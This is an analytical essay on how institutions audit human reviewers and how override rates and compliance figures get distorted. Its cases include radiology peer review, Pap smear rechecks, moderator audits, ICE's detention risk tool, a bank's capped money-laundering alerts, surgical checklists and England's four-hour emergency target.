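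Checking only hard cases finds the most errors, but it would lead the manager to overestimate the total, expecting 85 errors in the 1,000 cases instead of 40. To avoid this, he can check, for example, 40 hard cases and 10 easy ones, then count each hard case as 10 and each easy one as 60. The checker finds 3.5 errors on average, and the estimate for all 1,000 cases again averages 40. Pinterest uses a similar method to estimate how often users see posts that break its rules. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), the company uses software risk scores to guide the sampling, then reweights the results to represent the whole platform.

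### Radiologists who scored one another

American radiologists have rechecked one another's work on a very large scale through RADPEER, a programme the American College of Radiology (ACR) started in 2002. When a patient returns for another scan, the radiologist usually looks at the earlier images and a colleague's report on them. In RADPEER she also scores that report, from 1 if she agrees with it to 4 for the most serious disagreement. The head of the practice can then compare radiologists by the scores their reports receive.

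To gain American College of Radiology (ACR) accreditation for most kinds of scan, a practice had to take part in some form of peer review. ACR's *RADPEER*, a guide for practices, sets no minimum number of reviews and lets each group choose its own target. In a 2018 survey, 92% of respondents said they used the RADPEER programme to meet accreditation requirements.

Orenstein's *Peerless Review* describes sampled quality scoring at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, where software picked two random cases a day for each radiologist to score. Radiologists could close a case and skip it, and Jennifer Broder, who was in charge of quality in the department, said many skipped cases that were too hard or contained a mistake. About 99% of the scores were 1s. RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018) reports that Broder didn't believe these scores, partly because she kept finding mistakes in her own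 work that nobody had pointed out.

According to Broder, Lahey wasn't using the scores for anything, but her colleagues still worried about who would see them and whether they would reach the office that approves doctors to practise at the hospital. Staff behaved as if the scores had consequences, although the department intended something like diagnostic use.

Other evidence suggests that radiologists avoid demanding cases. Jason Itri and colleagues found that radiologists often skipped CT and MRI scans, which take longer to review, according to Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*.

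The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas required each radiologist to recheck a number of cases equal to 5% of those she read. The hospital's software assigned some of these, and radiologists could add others themselves. In *Comparison of Error Detection Rates in Mandatory vs. Voluntary Professional Peer Review*, McEnery, Riley and Steele report disagreement in 1.11% of the 46,391 assigned reviews and 2.37% of the 77,723 voluntary ones. The voluntary rate should have been lower if radiologists had mainly chosen easy cases. McEnery and colleagues think that radiologists bothered to submit a case when they had noticed a mistake, but seldom when they agreed.

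Radiologists at the two hospitals may have behaved differently because the rules were different. At Lahey, a radiologist who came across a colleague's mistake could skip the case and review one without a mistake instead. At MD Anderson, she could report the mistake voluntarily, but she had to submit a review of an assigned case whatever she found. The assigned reviews should give a better estimate of the error rate if radiologists scored them honestly, although disagreeing meant typing a reason and agreeing took only one click.

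### How much disagreement went unreported

*Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later* (Chaudhry, Del Gaizo and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 survey to which more than 300 practices responded. Radiology Business reports that 31% of respondents said people at their practice under-reported significant disagreements, while 44% said they did not. About half mentioned fear of being graded by peers, and 35% felt awkward about judging senior colleagues. Respondents also worried about lawsuits, since a patient's lawyer might obtain the scores.

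Outside reviewers find more errors than internal ones. *IMAGE INTERPRETATION DISCREPANCY RATES MEASURED BY EXTERNAL PEER REVIEW* (2013) reports a significant error rate of 3.5%, and describes such rates as up to ten times those from internal review. The organisation behind the study offers external review, so it had an interest in this result. RADPEER rates might also be low for innocent reasons. Radiologists disagree on as many as 30% of cases in some blinded studies, but abnormal scans give them more to disagree about, and *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* points out that these studies contain more abnormal scans than ordinary practice does and that their readers record a wider range of findings.

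A change at Loyola, a hospital in Illinois, gives better evidence of whether reviewers who report few disagreements really agree or are reluctant to report them. Three groups, 24 radiologists in all, began using software that prompted them to review random earlier scans and hid the name of the colleague who had written the report. Another 14 radiologists did not switch. *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase*, by Yacoub and colleagues, compared the four months before and after the change and found a marked rise in the significant disagreements that the first group reported. Their scans are unlikely to have become much harder to read within a few months. However, the groups were not assigned at random, and the software changed how cases were selected at the same time as it hid names, so either change could have caused the rise.

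### Replacing scores with discussion

In 2017 David Larson and colleagues proposed that radiologists replace scoring one another with what Larson called "peer learning". Radiologists submit mistakes they come across and "great calls", where a colleague spotted something difficult. A group then discusses the cases, usually without knowing who read the scan. Patient Safety Learning's *Peer feedback, learning, and improvement* summarises the proposal, which responded to a report on diagnostic errors from the American Institute of Medicine. The institute had called for a culture in which doctors discuss mistakes without fear of punishment.

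The ACR has moved towards this view. In *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (2020), a meeting report, Larson, Broder and colleagues conclude that nearly 20 years of experience had not shown scored review to be a valid measure of radiologists' performance or to have a meaningful effect on it. In 2021 the ACR began to accept peer learning as a second route to accreditation (ACR, *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation*). A practice that chooses this route must promise not to use the peer learning discussions to evaluate any individual's performance.

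Scored review remains acceptable, and practices that use it must allow for random selection. Sharpe, Tarrant and colleagues (2023) surveyed ACR members in early 2022 for *Current State of Peer Learning in Radiology* and found that 53% used peer learning and 29% did not. Only 6% replied, and members who liked peer learning may have been more likely to reply. In 2026 the ACR announced a successor to RADPEER that combines scored review with peer learning.

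Peer learning also has numerical targets. Current ACR accreditation rules require each practice to set a minimum number of case submissions and learning activities per radiologist, and to document each year how many radiologists met it. A radiologist who is two submissions short in December can meet the minimum by submitting a trivial miss and a friend's great call. She has less reason to hide serious mistakes than under RADPEER, because peer learning doesn't assign scores.

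### Whether peer learning finds more errors

Departments that switched from score-based peer review to peer learning recorded many more cases. The comparison at Lahey covers the ten months before and after the change. *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* (Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues, 2018) covers a large group practice. Itri and colleagues compared a year of random reviews with a year of submitted cases in one abdominal imaging department.

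| | Scored review | Peer learning or submitted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lahey, ten months each | 64 discrepancies | 488 discrepancies |
| Sharpe and colleagues, monthly average | 3 discrepancies | 36 "learning opportunities" |
| Itri and colleagues, one year each | 44 minor errors in nearly 1,700 cases, none more serious | 60 minor, 94 significant and 36 major errors |

These differences are far too large to be chance, but they exaggerate how much better the new method is at finding errors. Radiologists in Itri's department submitted cases because somebody already knew of an error, so all 190 contained one, whereas a "learning opportunity" need not be a mistake. Much of the increase probably consists of errors that radiologists used to notice but not report. Reporting them still helps, because colleagues can learn from a mistake only if they hear about it. But the published comparisons mostly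 count submissions, meetings and projects, and a rise in those doesn't establish that radiologists later missed fewer tumours.

Submitted cases also can't show how many errors a department makes. *Peer Review*, an editorial from an academic hospital, reports results from both methods over the same six years. Chest radiologists there scored 9,441 of about 385,000 scans and found 244 serious errors, while radiologists and other doctors entered 361 errors in an open database. The editorial favours the database because the scored reviews took about 157 hours of radiologists' time, or 39 minutes per serious error found.

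Only the scored reviews can be used to estimate the total number of serious errors. Reviewers found serious errors in 2.6% of the cases they scored. If that rate held for all 385,000 scans, the radiologists made about 10,000 serious errors, and the two systems together recorded at most 605 of them, or about 6%. With the database alone, the hospital might have thought that the 361 errors recorded there were most of the total.

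People who recheck automated decisions would probably find fewer errors than radiologists who recheck old reports. A radiologist scoring an old report also has a newer scan, on which a faint shadow from two years earlier may have become an obvious tumour. Someone rechecking a refused insurance claim usually has only the file the first reviewer had. She also sees that the software and a colleague reached the same decision, which makes it harder to judge the claim independently.

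### One in ten negative smears

American law has required a sampling quota in cervical screening for decades. A laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist examines cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that may lead to it. Most smears are negative, and a missed abnormality may not be discovered for years.

In 1987 Walt Bogdanich reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that some laboratories, known as "Pap mills", were missing cancers on Pap smears because they paid screeners by the slide and let them read far too many. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The rules under that law limit a screener to 100 slides a day and require a second, qualified person to recheck at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists call negative. The sample must include cases chosen at random and cases from women at high risk, and the laboratory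 must finish the recheck before it reports those results.

The main criticism is that a 10% sample leaves 90% of the negative smears unchecked. A random sample of that size contains about a tenth of the missed abnormalities, and the second reader will overlook some of those. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening*, a review of the research, reports that smear tests detect between 30% and 87% of abnormalities. If the second reader catches 70% of the missed abnormalities in the sample, random rechecking finds about 7% of all the first reader's misses. Drawing part of the sample from high-risk women finds more, but how many more depends on how well the laboratory can identify those women.

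Random rechecking is also slow to identify a poor screener. Suppose two screeners each read 10,000 smears a year, 200 of them abnormal. The careful one misses 20 and the poor one misses 80. After three months, a 10% recheck by someone who catches 70% of misses will have found an average of about 0.35 errors by the careful screener and 1.4 by the poor one. There is roughly a one in four chance that it has found no errors by the poor screener, and a 30% chance that it has found at least one by the careful screener. After a year the averages are 1.4 and 5.6, which makes the two easier to tell apart, but by then the laboratory has sent out most of the wrong results.

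Cancers are rarer still. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* covers about three million smears in Poland between 2010 and 2013, and identifies 613 negative results in women who were later diagnosed with invasive cervical cancer. That is about one in 4,800 negative smears. Someone rechecking negative smears at random would have to read thousands to find one of these, but would find missed early changes more often.

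A laboratory can find errors much faster by rereading the old smears of women who turn out to be ill. In a Danish study, *Smear misclassification in a cervical cancer screening programme* (Lynge, Arffmann and colleagues, 1993), two pathologists reread 633 old negative smears from 60 women who later developed invasive cancer and from similar women who did not. They judged 35 of the smears positive. The odds of having at least one such smear were 22 times as high among the women with cancer. American rules similarly require a laboratory that finds cancer or a serious precancerous change to reread any negative smears it still has from that woman's previous five years. This can reveal a careless screener, but it comes years late for that patient.

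The Polish audit also had a problem that would affect any check in which the people under review supply the files. Laboratories refused or were unable to hand over some of the slides, so the experts received only 431 of the 613. The missing slides resembled the others on nearly all the recorded characteristics, but nobody could reread them to see whether they contained more mistakes.

The 10% rule still gives a screener a reason to be careful, since a colleague may recheck any smear she calls negative. It can't make up for a screener who reads too fast, which the limit of 100 slides a day addresses more directly.

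### Moderators and the auditor's answer

Social media companies have scored individual content moderators on samples of their decisions. Moderators decide whether posts, often flagged by software, break the network's rules. In 2019 Casey Newton reported in *The Verge* on a site in Phoenix, Arizona, where the contractor Cognizant employed moderators for Facebook. Each week an auditor checked about 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions. Facebook's target was 95% accuracy, and moderators with low scores could lose their jobs. Moderators contested marks against them, and some confronted auditors in person.

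The sample size helps explain why. With 50 decisions, two errors give a score of 96% and three give 94%, so one decision being marked wrong can determine whether a moderator meets the target.

| Moderator's true accuracy | Chance of scoring below 95% in a week |
|---|---|
| 98% | 8% |
| 95% | 46% |
| 90% | 89% |

A moderator whose true accuracy equals the company's target will miss it in almost half of all weeks by chance. A single week's score helps somewhat to distinguish good moderators from poor ones, but it is a weak basis for dismissing anyone close to the target.

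A moderator's quality score depends on whether the auditor agrees with her decisions, so she scores best by predicting the auditor's answer. If she thinks a joke is probably within the rules but knows that this auditor usually wants such jokes removed, she protects her score by removing it. This habit is harmless and makes decisions more consistent when the auditor applies the policy correctly, but when he is wrong, moderators who would have decided correctly adopt his mistake and their scores rise.

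Appeals correct some of the auditor's mistakes, but only those that lower the moderator's score. If the auditor wrongly marks two good decisions as errors and overlooks two real errors, the mistakes cancel out and the score is accurate. The moderator will contest the first two and has no reason to mention the others, so a successful appeal leaves her score too high.

No account from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe how companies score individual moderators in as much detail as Newton's. Recent publications are mostly about measuring decisions across a whole platform. Meta's *Precision*, updated in December 2025, explains that the company samples posts it has acted against and estimates what share broke the rules. The figure leaves out harmful posts that reviewers wrongly allowed, much as the Patent Office's second review of allowances left out good applications that examiners had rejected.

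Companies have also tried to improve the reference answers they use to judge reviewers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a hierarchy with the experts who write the policy at the top, highly trained specialists who produce the reference answers in the middle, and a large workforce of ordinary reviewers at the bottom. The medical AI company Qure.ai mixes cases with known answers into its data labelers' work. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, the company explains that it freezes a copy of each answer so that a later edit by the expert can't change old scores. It also measures each kind of task differently because, for example, two good translations of the same sentence may share hardly any words.

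Better reference answers reduce the auditor's errors but do not eliminate them. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023), from Google, acknowledges that many audits involve human error and subjective measures. In *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) analysed 36,400 human ratings of the safety of AI-generated conversations and found detection rates of 39.1% for Asian raters and 28.7% for white raters. In their simulations, diverse teams of eight to ten people reached a reliability of at least 70%, against 62% for smaller, more uniform teams. Few employers would pay ten people to recheck each sampled decision. When a single auditor does it, a moderator's score depends partly on who that auditor is.

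## When institutions change the statistic instead of the review

An institution can lower its override rate without changing how its reviewers work. It can alter the system until reviewers agree with it, leave some cases out of the count, or record checks that staff only partly carried out. American immigration authorities altered the tool that recommends whom to detain, and a lawsuit later forced them to release documents describing the changes.

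### The detention tool and its first overrides

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people the government wants to deport. The law requires it to detain some of them. ICE can detain the rest without bond, detain them unless they pay a bond, or release them under supervision. In 2012 it began using software called the Risk Classification Assessment, which was in use across the country by the end of January 2013. An officer fills in up to 178 fields about a person's record, health and family. The software rates the person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high, and usually recommends what to do. A supervisor makes the final decision and must give a written reason for any override.

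The DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a review by the watchdog of ICE's parent department, compares the tool's recommendations with the final decisions from July 30, 2012 to the end of 2013:

| Recommendation | Detained without bond | Detained with a bond option | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 | 119,674 |
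| Detain with a bond option | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 | 64,892 |
| Release | 252 | 267 | 1,039 | 1,558 |
| Supervisor to determine | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 | 41,971 |

Supervisors overrode the tool in 49,861 of the 228,095 cases (21.9%). In 86% of these overrides, the tool recommended a bond option and the supervisor removed it. Between January and August 2014, after ICE changed the tool, the override rate was 7.6%.

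Both percentages understate how often supervisors disagreed, because the denominator includes cases in which they had nothing to disagree with. In 18.4% of the early cases the result was "supervisor to determine", so the supervisor could detain or release the person without overriding anything. Without these cases, the override rate was 26.8% in the first period and about 9.0% in 2014.

### The scoring changes of 2014

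In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) describe how ICE changed the tool. They draw on more than 1,700 pages of internal documents that they and others obtained through information requests and a lawsuit. They are strong critics of immigration detention, but the evidence on this point comes from ICE. In a memo, headquarters told field offices that the January 2014 changes would bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions its staff were already making. It expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations".

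The tool adds up points for danger and for flight risk, and the two totals determine the recommendation. ICE changed the points for particular facts, the totals that separate low from medium and high risk, and the recommendation for some combinations of risks. Where the table has an arrow, the recommendation changed in January 2014:

| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
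| Low flight risk | Release | Supervisor to determine | Bond option |
| Medium flight risk | Supervisor to determine → release | Supervisor to determine | Bond option → no bond |
| High flight risk | Bond option → supervisor to determine | Bond option | Bond option → no bond |

Suppose a man with a low flight risk has one recent conviction, for possessing cocaine. In 2013 the conviction counted for two points and the low-danger band went up to four, so the tool recommended release. A supervisor who detained him had to override the tool and explain why. In 2014 the conviction counted for four points and the low-danger band ended at three, so the tool rated him a medium danger and left the decision to the supervisor. She could then detain him without an override or an explanation.

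Other changes made disagreement easier to see. For example, a woman with no criminal record might have lived for years at the same address with her child, an American citizen. If nothing else affected her score, these ties gave her −4 points for flight risk in 2013, which counted as medium, and the tool left the decision open. In 2014 they gave her −9 points, which counted as low, and the tool recommended release, so a supervisor who wanted to detain her had to override it.

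The "supervisor to determine" category also shrank overall, from 18.4% of cases to 15.7%, so growth in that category can't explain the drop in overrides. But it did take in some people, like the man with the drug conviction, whose detention would previously have counted as an override.

### Other reasons for the drop

Part of the drop came from correcting a plain mistake in the tool. Early in 2013, the most common cause of overrides was expedited removal, which is fast deportation without a hearing before a judge. The law requires ICE to detain people in this process, but the tool was recommending a bond option for them. By August 2013, ICE had programmed the tool to recommend detention automatically. The first period ended after that, so the 21.9% already includes some months with the correction.

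The second most common cause was drink-driving. Some field offices refused bond to anyone with a drink-driving record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. Supervisors removed the bond option in about 30% of cases that involved a drink-driving charge or conviction. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE's designers planned to check the scores against current policy and change them if necessary. ICE could instead have asked the stricter offices to justify their rule.

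Koulish and Calvo (2019) suggest in *The Human Factor* that staff may also have become used to the tool. They analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers' rate of dissent fell from 30% to about 15% in the year after the 2012 presidential election, while the same version of the tool was in use. However, the correction for expedited removal came in the same year and may have contributed to the fall.

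Dissent also rose while the version stayed the same, from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. Koulish and Calvo examined 44 days around the officers' union's endorsement of Donald Trump, during which officers dissented from 26% of the low-danger ratings. On the Tuesday and Wednesday after the endorsement, they dissented from 43.5% and 53.1%. Two days are weak evidence of the endorsement's effect, but the longer rise suggests that an override rate can depend on politics as well as on the tool and the files.

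The overall rate also hid a difference between kinds of cases. Under the version in use in 2016, officers had almost stopped questioning high-danger ratings, which led to detention. They dissented from fewer than 2% of these ratings, compared with about a fifth of low-danger ones.

### Learning from overrides or copying them

ICE had a reasonable defence, which was that an agency should learn from its staff. When supervisors make the same change 43,000 times, the tool's designers ought to find out why. ICE told the Inspector General that it had compared recommendations with decisions for every category of crime and every flight-risk factor. The tool was meant to make decisions more consistent and in line with agency policy, and ICE described some overrides as "even desirable".

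The difficulty is that copying reviewers' decisions into the system lowers the override rate whether or not those decisions were right. In the earlier example, a system makes 40 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a careful reviewer overrides 50 decisions, 30 of them correctly. Suppose another reviewer also overrides 50, because he refuses everyone with a certain old conviction, and is right in only five cases. The designers rewrite the system to reproduce one reviewer's decisions on the same cases:

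| Reviewer copied | System's errors before | System's errors after | Override rate before | Override rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 30 | 5% | 0% |
| Refuses by habit | 40 | 80 | 5% | 0% |

In both rows, the final decisions are the same as before the rewrite. The careful reviewer's corrections have improved the system, while the other reviewer's habit has doubled its errors. A manager who looks only at the override rate sees equal success in both rows, and loses the record of disagreement that might have led him to question the habit.

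An agency that is learning should therefore be able to show, with evidence other than the overrides, that the old recommendations were wrong. It could run the old and new versions on the same past cases and, where they differ, check which was right against a legal rule, a later event, or the judgment of someone who has not seen the reviewer's decision. If the only evidence is that staff kept disagreeing, the change may hide their disagreement, even if nobody intended that.

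The correction for expedited removal passes this test, because the law settled what the tool should have recommended. The change for drug possession does not pass on the evidence available. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based it on supervisors' decisions to detain, without evidence that people the tool had rated a low danger were committing crimes after release. They had asked for the data behind the risk factors and their weights, and for the evidence behind the changes, but ICE's parent department gave them no documents showing where the scoring came from. Such data may exist, but ICE had good reason to produce it when critics were questioning the tool.

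The Inspector General reached a similar view of ICE's measures. Headquarters did not check how often people the tool recommended for release absconded, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had decided not to release. ICE objected that the tool wasn't supposed to predict judges' rulings. The Inspector General replied that ICE's measures, as ICE described them, mostly covered whether officers completed the assessment and whether the tool's recommendations matched what officers would have decided anyway.

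Checking outcomes would have been hard, because ICE could not observe whether a detained person would have absconded if released. It could still have tracked what happened to the people it did release. It could also have compared strict and lenient offices, much as researchers compare strict and lenient bail judges, although offices near the border see different people from offices in Chicago.

### A tool that never recommends release

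ICE moved further from measuring risk in February 2015, when it rewrote the scores to follow the Obama administration's deportation priorities. Anyone who had entered the country without authorization after January 1, 2014, received 14 points for flight risk, and nine were enough for a high rating. Strong family ties could subtract only a few points. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone. Evans and Koulish argue that a recent arrival isn't necessarily likely to flee, and that the "high flight risk" rating supervisors saw reflected a policy preference.

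In 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor, even for someone with the lowest possible scores.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of this change to estimate its effect. Actual releases fell by about half, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. At 350,000 decisions a year, the low end of Evans and Koulish's range for the tool's use, that is about 17,500 fewer releases a year, although judges may later have released some of those people. The administration wanted more detention anyway, but a general tightening of policy would be less likely to reduce releases at the moment the tool changed.

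Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, so a manager watching that figure would have noticed little change even though releases had fallen by half. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool to order a release. Adding a second human reviewer therefore made it harder to depart from the tool.

ICE adjusted the tool to its staff in 2014. If a new recommendation can change what officers decide, as Hausman's finding suggests, some of the agreement that year may have come from officers following the revised tool. The override rate can't separate this effect from that of ICE's adjustment.

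### Missing reasons and missing assessments

The written reasons for overrides should help an agency decide which overrides to learn from, but a later Inspector General's report found many of the reasons inadequate, according to a summary in the trade publication HSToday, *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3%. The Inspector General examined a sample of 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them, or 71%. If the sample was representative, about 8,400 of the 11,754 releases were insufficiently justified.

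A release can be right even if it is poorly explained. The supervisor may have had a good reason and written only "per policy", or the detention centre may have been full. But nobody can tell from such a record whether to correct the supervisor or the tool.

The Inspector General's sample covered only releases, so a supervisor who detained someone on the tool's advice did not have to worry about it. The Patent Office's second check similarly covered allowances but not rejections. Of the 11,754 people, 11,608 had a high flight-risk rating, while only 328 had a high rating for danger to the public. If ICE was still using the 2015 scores, many of them may have received the high flight-risk rating mainly because they had arrived recently.

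ICE also had no assessment for 79,977 of 244,376 detained people (33%) in 2023, down from 43% in 2022. HSToday reports that the Newark and New York offices completed every required assessment, while Denver completed 24.7%. Officers in Houston, where the figure was 31.1%, claimed that each field office could "do things their way". People without an assessment aren't counted in an override rate, so the national rate mostly reflects the offices that used the tool.

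These gaps had persisted partly because nobody was responsible for finding them. The office that oversaw the process disbanded in January 2017, and ICE did not reassign the job. ICE accepted the Inspector General's recommendations to assign an office to the task and to write a formal policy, including rules for justifying departures from the tool.

### Absconders who left the count

ICE's figures on supervised release changed because of who was being supervised. The Intensive Supervision Appearance Program monitors people outside detention, for example with ankle bracelets or telephone calls that use voice recognition. It is meant to make sure they come to court and obey deportation orders. Of the people whose participation ended each year, the share that ICE reported as having absconded fell from 10.79% in 2010 to 4.86% in 2012.

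In 2011, however, ICE began taking people off the programme before their cases were over. Some could not be deported because their own countries would not accept them. Others had been obeying the rules but faced a long wait for a hearing, and ICE thought it impractical to keep GPS monitors on them for years. This was a sensible use of a limited budget, but each early exit was counted as a participation that ended without absconding, even if the person disappeared a month later.

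The Inspector General's figures make it possible to see how much the early exits affected the rate. The last column leaves out everyone whom ICE recorded as "no longer required to participate":

| Contract year | Participation ended | Of which no longer required | Absconded | Reported rate | Rate without those no longer required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8,591 | 3,644 | 927 | 10.79% | 18.7% |
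| 2011 | 12,268 | 6,462 | 982 | 8.00% | 16.9% |
| 2012 | 17,524 | 11,392 | 851 | 4.86% | 13.9% |

The rate falls by about a quarter on this count, compared with more than half in the reported figures. The programme may therefore have improved. The number of absconders fell by 8% even though 57% more people were in the programme at some time during the year, which also suggests improvement.

But the adjusted rate isn't the true one either. It leaves out people who had mostly been complying, which makes the programme look worse, and it still misses anyone who fled after leaving. If 1,040 (about 9%) of the 11,392 people no longer required to participate in 2012 later absconded, that year's rate would be back at 10.79%. The 2010 rate would also rise if ICE counted later absconders from that year. ICE can't say how far absconding fell without following people after they leave.

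The Inspector General therefore recommended new measures of the programme's effectiveness. ICE agreed but said it had found it difficult to measure how participation affects people's later behaviour. The review contains no sign that ICE began the early exits to improve its figures. But changing who took part while keeping the old formula made the reported rate misleading.

The same thing could happen with reviewers of automated decisions. An insurer might let its software settle the simplest claims alone and send only the rest to clinicians. The override rate would then rise, even if every clinician worked as before. If the insurer removed the disputed claims from review instead, the rate would fall. To compare the rates before and after either change, the insurer would have to calculate both for the same kinds of claim.

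### Alerts that a bank never generated

U.S. Bank limited its reviewers' workload by restricting what its software flagged. The software monitored transactions for possible money laundering, and staff investigated the alerts. In a 2018 settlement with federal authorities, the bank's parent company accepted a statement of facts according to which the bank had for years capped the number of alerts based on staffing rather than risk.

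Many banks reported too much because they feared fines. U.S. Bank reported too little, because suspicious transactions beyond the cap never reached a person. It met the capacity condition, V × L ≤ C, by reducing V. A regulator who checked whether staff reviewed alerts on time might have found nothing wrong, since the staff had a manageable number of them.

Every monitoring system needs a threshold, and raising one is reasonable if the alerts below it are nearly all worthless. The bank had tested its limits by having staff examine some transactions that fell just below them. According to the prosecutors, between 30% and 80% of those transactions led to a suspicious activity report. That was strong evidence that the limits were too strict, but in 2012 the bank stopped the tests and kept the limits.

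When the bank later re-examined six months of transactions without the old limits, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 additional reports. About one new alert in 11 led to a report, a much lower share than in the tests, presumably because the tests covered only activity just below the limits. The bank and its parent agreed to pay $613 million in total. That sum also covered other failures, including the bank's handling of a payday lender's accounts, so it doesn't measure the harm the limits did.

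### Surgical checklists recorded as complete

An institution can also report a review that did not fully take place without changing its system or its denominator. Many hospitals require the surgical team to pause before the first cut and go through a checklist aloud, confirming details such as the patient's name, the operation, allergies and antibiotics. A nurse then records in the computer that the team has completed the list.

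Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, sent observers to 142 children's operations at one hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision checklist in all 142, but the observers saw no team carry out every item. On average, teams completed four of the 13. They nearly always confirmed the patient's name and the procedure, so the records had some basis. But the form had one box for all 13 items, so a nurse who had heard only some of them had to tick it or hold up the operation.

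*Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted checklists. Ontario hospitals had to publish their compliance, and nearly all reported using the checklist in almost every operation. The share of patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier trial at eight hospitals around the world, deaths had fallen from 1.5% to 0.8%.

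Partial use of the checklist, like that seen by Levy's observers, might explain Ontario's modest results, but Urbach and colleagues did not watch any operations. Ontario's hospitals were also already safer, so a checklist had fewer deaths to prevent, and the study covered only three months on either side of the change. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a very slight rise. A hospital would have to send observers to a sample of operations and compare what they see with what the computer records to learn whether its teams are using the checklist.

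## Whether targets can improve review on balance, and which safeguards help

A target can do more good than harm even when people game it. English hospitals are the best-studied example. When the government limited how long patients could spend in emergency departments, hospitals found ways to make their figures look better than their actual performance. But patients also left sooner and, according to the most detailed study, fewer of them died.

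### The four-hour target and how hospitals gamed it

From 2004, hospitals in England had to admit, transfer or send home 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010. In the early years it also published a "star rating" for each hospital, and managers who kept missing the target risked losing their jobs. By 2011, a hospital that fell below 95% in any week also paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice the average payment for an emergency visit.

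*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) shows that the reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. It also describes how hospitals gamed their targets. Some drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations for the period in which the government measured them. Some left patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from other calls. To meet a separate limit on waits for a bed, staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

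One hospital met a target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

According to the official figures, 96% of emergency patients left within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey reported the same. The gap may come from patients' memories, hospitals' record-keeping, or both. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waits became shorter, though by less than the official figures imply. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the hospitals' data.

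Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for gaming and effort substitution (staff neglecting whatever the target leaves out) in all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They found dramatic reductions in waiting times and no evidence of either problem. This is compatible with Bevan and Hood's account if some hospitals gamed the target but too few did so to affect the national results. Bevan and Hood drew on inspections, surveys and individual cases, which can show that a form of gaming exists but not how common it is.

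### More admissions and fewer deaths

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no systematic data from before the four-hour target, and no hospitals were exempt from it, so they estimated its effect from the large spike in departures just before four hours. They examined what happened to the patients in this spike, whereas Bevan and Hood count a similar peak as a sign of gaming.

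They grouped visits by length in ten-minute steps and fitted a smooth curve to visits under three hours and over about six hours and 40 minutes. They then extended the curve across the gap to estimate how many patients would have left at each point without the target. On this estimate, the target shortened visits in the affected range by 21 minutes on average. Patients who left before four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner.

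Estimating the effect on deaths also requires adjusting for the mix of patients, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Suppose 80% of the patients who left in the fourth hour would have left then anyway and had a 2.6% chance of dying within 30 days, while the other 20% would have stayed longer and had a 4% chance. If the target had no effect on health, 2.88% of the group should die. If only 2.48% die, the target has reduced deaths by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. These death rates are hypothetical, but Gruber and colleagues found a reduction of the same size, which amounts to about one fewer death for every 250 patients who left in the fourth hour.

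| Outcome for patients who left in the fourth hour | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Admission to hospital | Up 4.6 percentage points (12%) |
| Tests in the emergency department | Up 4.6% |
| Length of hospital stay, number of procedures | No detectable change |
| Cost of care over 30 days | Up about 5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | Down 0.4 percentage points (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | Down 3.1% |

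The target did distort decisions. Doctors admitted more people without a detectable increase in treatment, so many of the extra admissions were probably made to end the measured wait. Gruber and colleagues estimate that each year of life saved cost about $43,000, assuming that the benefit lasts a year and that there are no later costs. That is slightly above the range the British health service usually accepts.

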